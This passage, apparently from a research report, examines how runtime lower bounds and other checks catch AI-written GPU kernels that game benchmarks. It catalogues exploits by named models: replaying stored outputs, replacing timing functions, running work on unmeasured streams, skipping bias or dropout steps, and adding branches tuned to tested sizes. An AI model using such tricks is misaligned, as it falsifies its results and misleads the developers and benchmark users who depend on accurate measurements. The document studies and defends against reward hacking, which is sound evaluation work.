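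A program that copies its stored answer is harder to detect than one that returns it without copying. For the 4096 × 4096 matrix product, copying the output takes 0.040 ms on an H100, well below the FP16 bound of 0.183 ms. For ReLU, copying the output takes as long as computing it, so the program can't run faster than the bound.

On very small tasks, even a program that does almost nothing can run slower than the bound. The fastest kernels in the DeepSeek study took about 2 microseconds on a B200, a minimum set by launch and scheduling time. If no kernel can run faster than this, the check can't flag cheating on a memory-bound task on that GPU unless the task moves more than about 18 million bytes.

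Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that read garbage but passed the correctness check with a claimed speedup of 104.89 times. The task combined a matrix product, dropout (which randomly sets some numbers to zero) and softmax. On an H100, PyTorch typically takes 21.6 times as long as the fused bound for short sequences like the one in this task. If the ratio was similar on Wafer's hardware, the kernel ran in about a fifth of the bound, and a check against the bound would have flagged it.

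**Skipping a small step** hardly changes the minimum runtime. Suppose a task multiplies the two 4096 × 4096 matrices and then adds a bias, a fixed number for each column. The bias takes 16.8 million additions, while the matrix product takes 137 billion operations. Leaving out the bias saves about 0.01% of the arithmetic, far less than the 10% margin, but could make every value in the output wrong. Hari and colleagues found that kernels from all their models skipped steps such as bias, dropout and clamping (limiting numbers to a fixed range).

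**Code that works only for the tested inputs** may also take as long as correct code. A kernel that replaces a complicated function with a fitted straight line still has to read every input and write every output, so its minimum runtime on a memory-bound task is unchanged. GPT-5.5's ReLU program was an exception because it didn't read or write any data.

**Library calls** do all the required work, so the runtime can't reveal them.

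### How common gaming is in other tests

Of the 589 submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected from SOL-ExecBench, 330 had faults other than a precision downgrade.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of the 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 41% |
| Ran work on unmeasured streams | 100 | 30% |
| Replayed a stored output | 67 | 20% |
| Rarer exploits | 29 | 9% |

The rarer exploits included running work on a separate CPU thread and skipping the calculation after the first successful correctness check. Most of the 330 falsified the time instead of skipping work, in contrast to Hari and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Hari and colleagues timed kernels with an external profiler, which generated code can't alter as easily as a timer in its own process. Lin and colleagues don't say how many of the 330 reported a runtime below the bound.

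Zhang and colleagues confirmed four hacks (0.9%) among the 453 fast kernels that passed their stricter tests. The share of incorrect kernels is probably higher, because they counted only kernels that both of their language-model reviewers flagged. They say the eight kernels that only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged contained wrong simplifications whose results stayed within the tolerance.

On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard test but failed the stricter ones. Some of these failures were honest mistakes, such as a formula for the variance that loses accuracy when the inputs are very large or very small.

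The four confirmed hacks show how little a runtime can reveal:

- A kernel for a loss function multiplied each prediction by the label for its row instead of its column. The answer is an average over about a billion random numbers, so the mistake barely changed it. The kernel read the whole 4.3-billion-byte matrix, as an honest one would, and so couldn't beat the bound. Its speedup was 8.3.
- A kernel calculated running products of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1. After about 150 numbers, the product is too small for FP32 and becomes exactly zero. The kernel filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped each row at that point. Its speedup was 4.3.
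- A kernel for an image network replaced the final scaling of its output with a constant, for a speedup of 1.1.
- A program for a recurrent network started from zeros instead of random numbers, for a speedup of 1.02.

Only the running-product kernel could run faster than the bound. A kernel that reads and writes the full matrix takes at least 1.79 ms on an H200. The running-product kernel writes the full output but reads less than 1% of the input, so it could finish in about half that time. The check would flag it if it used more than about 56% of the H200's memory bandwidth.

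However, this hack is also the easiest of the four to defend. The code stops only when the product is exactly zero, so the result would be wrong only if a later input were infinite or not a number. This is much like a search that stops at the first match. The flag would miss the other three hacks and probably catch this one, which is arguably honest.

### Kernels tuned to the tested settings

A program can also do all the required work during the test and then perform badly under other conditions. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied this with two sets of kernel tasks for Apple GPUs, one from scientific computing and one from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 revised each kernel over 10 to 15 rounds. A revision replaced the current version only if it scored higher on the tested settings, such as particular array sizes. Gallego then ran each final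 kernel on a setting that was never used during the revisions.

Of 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the tested settings, 16 (30%) did not keep that gain on the new setting. Ten were slower than the starting program there, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong results.

In one cryptographic task, every tested setting used polynomials of degree 2. Claude wrote a special branch for that degree, and the program became 8.1 times as fast. On polynomials of degree 3, it was 10% slower than the starting program. The task's instructions prohibited hard-coding the tested values as constants. Claude's program complied by reading the degree at runtime to choose the branch.

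The flag can't detect any of this, because these kernels do the full computation in the reported time on the tested settings. Gallego scored their performance as a share of the hardware limit, so the search already included a calculation much like the bound, and it still selected kernels that did well only on the tested settings.

Not all 16 failures were gaming. In two cases, the hardware was already so close to its limit on the new setting that no kernel could have gained much. Three others used strategies that happened to suit the tested data or sizes. The remaining 11 treated the tested settings differently from others, through either special branches or less obvious effects.

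However, three task descriptions accidentally revealed the new setting, and four kernels passed because the models had prepared for it. Adding those four gives 15 of 53, or 28%. These rates are uncertain because each model made only one run per task, and all runs used the same type of chip.

Whether tuning for a particular input size is cheating depends on the task. Gallego's tasks required code that worked well in general. Zhang and colleagues accept such tuning, so their tests change the input values but never the sizes. Benchmark designers have to state whether a kernel may be tuned for one size or must work well in general.

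### Checks that cover the gap

Other checks can catch many of the programs that stay slower than the bound, but they have their own gaps.

| Check | Can catch what the bound misses | Can miss what the bound catches |
|---|---|---|
| New input values | Slow programs that are wrong on other data | Correct programs with a false runtime |
| New sizes and settings, with timing | Kernels tuned only to the tested settings | Altered timers that make every setting look fast |
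| Fresh memory and new input addresses | Slow replays of a stored answer | Programs that return a constant |
| Protected timers | False runtimes above the bound | Skipped work with an accurate runtime |
| Code review | Missing steps and library calls | Precompiled code that reviewers can't read |

Of the new input values Zhang and colleagues tested, negative numbers exposed the most failures. But all four of their input sets are scaled versions of the same random numbers, so rows and columns stayed statistically alike and the faulty loss function passed every time. The researchers suggest having a language model read each kernel and write inputs designed to break it. Running a program twice on the same input can also help. Wafer caught its garbage-reading kernel after adding a check that the output stays the same.

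Hiding the test inputs from the model may prevent some gaming. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs and exact dimensions from the prompts for the four hacked tasks, the models no longer produced those hacks.

New settings have to be hard to guess. When Gallego removed the accidental disclosures from the task descriptions, the special branches that depended on them disappeared. But models can also guess standard values, such as common hash lengths. Two of the tests caught special branches only because the new sizes, 192 and 1,536, weren't powers of two. The harness also has to measure speed on the new setting, because eight of the nine kernels that were correct but tuned to the tested settings ran slower than the starting program on the new one.

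Adding more visible settings is an expensive alternative. Gallego proves a limit on how far a measured score can exceed a program's true average. If the search uses *N* randomly chosen settings and receives *k* bits of feedback, then with probability 1 − *β* the excess is at most

*B* × √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) ÷ 2*N*)

where *B* is the range of possible scores. Suppose there are three settings and ten rounds, and the search learns only whether each revision beat the previous best. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 1.33*B*, which guarantees nothing because a score can't be wrong by more than its full range. Reducing the limit to 0.1*B* would take about 530 settings. This is a worst-case guarantee, so typical errors may be much smaller, but it shows why a hidden setting is valuable.

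**Fresh memory** for each timed run prevents a program from recognising a repeated call by the address of its input. Lin and colleagues shift the addresses by 256 bytes before every run. They also require the output to be an ordinary PyTorch array, because some programs returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the harness compared it with the reference.

**Protected timers** can restrict honest programs. For example, Lin and colleagues prevent hidden work by banning extra streams in all kernels. They consider this acceptable because large language-model kernels usually gain little from extra streams.

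**Code review** can start with a text search for branches that test for particular settings. Gallego recommends this but also found failures that a search can't detect. In one kernel, Claude rewrote a shared routine without adding a branch. The change doubled the speed on the tested settings. But on the new setting, the routine appeared five times as often and overloaded the chip's registers, so the kernel took three times as long as the starting program. Another kernel contained a constant that was wrong by only 5 parts in 2<sup>33</sup>.

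Thorough reviews also take time. In the Manifund request, the developer of KernelBench-Hard budgets $5,000 for six months of work, mostly for checking individual runs for reward hacking.

### A higher bound

A cache-aware bound would let the check detect smaller omissions. Huang and colleagues found that counting repeated reads multiplied SOLAR's bounds by 2.06 on average and by up to ten for some tasks.

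If the bound for a task rises by a factor *c*, a kernel's efficiency relative to it rises by the same factor. The check then flags the kernel if it skips more than

1 − 0.9*ce*

of its work. With *c* = 2.06, the limit for GPT-5.2's kernels in the first table would fall from 66% to 29%, and the limit for GPT-5-mini's guided kernels from 81% to 61%.

The same calculation for the best accepted kernels gives an efficiency of 1.08, which would mean they run faster than the hardware allows. If the two studies' figures are comparable, the increase therefore can't apply equally to every task. An operation such as ReLU reads each number only once, so its bound doesn't change. A matrix product may also keep the same bound if the arithmetic takes longer than the repeated reads. The higher bound helps with tasks where limited memory on the chip makes data movement the bottleneck.

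An incorrect model of the cache could make the bound too high. In the 4096 × 4096 example, a tool that didn't account for larger blocks and data shared through the cache could set the bound at 0.66 ms, the memory time for blocks of 256 × 256 numbers. The real minimum is 0.183 ms, so the check would flag every good FP16 kernel. Comparing the bound with PyTorch's own runtimes may not reveal the error, because those runtimes are often longer than even the incorrect bound.

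A benchmark could withhold the score of any kernel whose runtime is more than 10% below the fused bound, and send kernels that beat only the cache-aware bound to a reviewer. An error in the cache model would then create extra work for the reviewer but wouldn't automatically remove a legitimate result.
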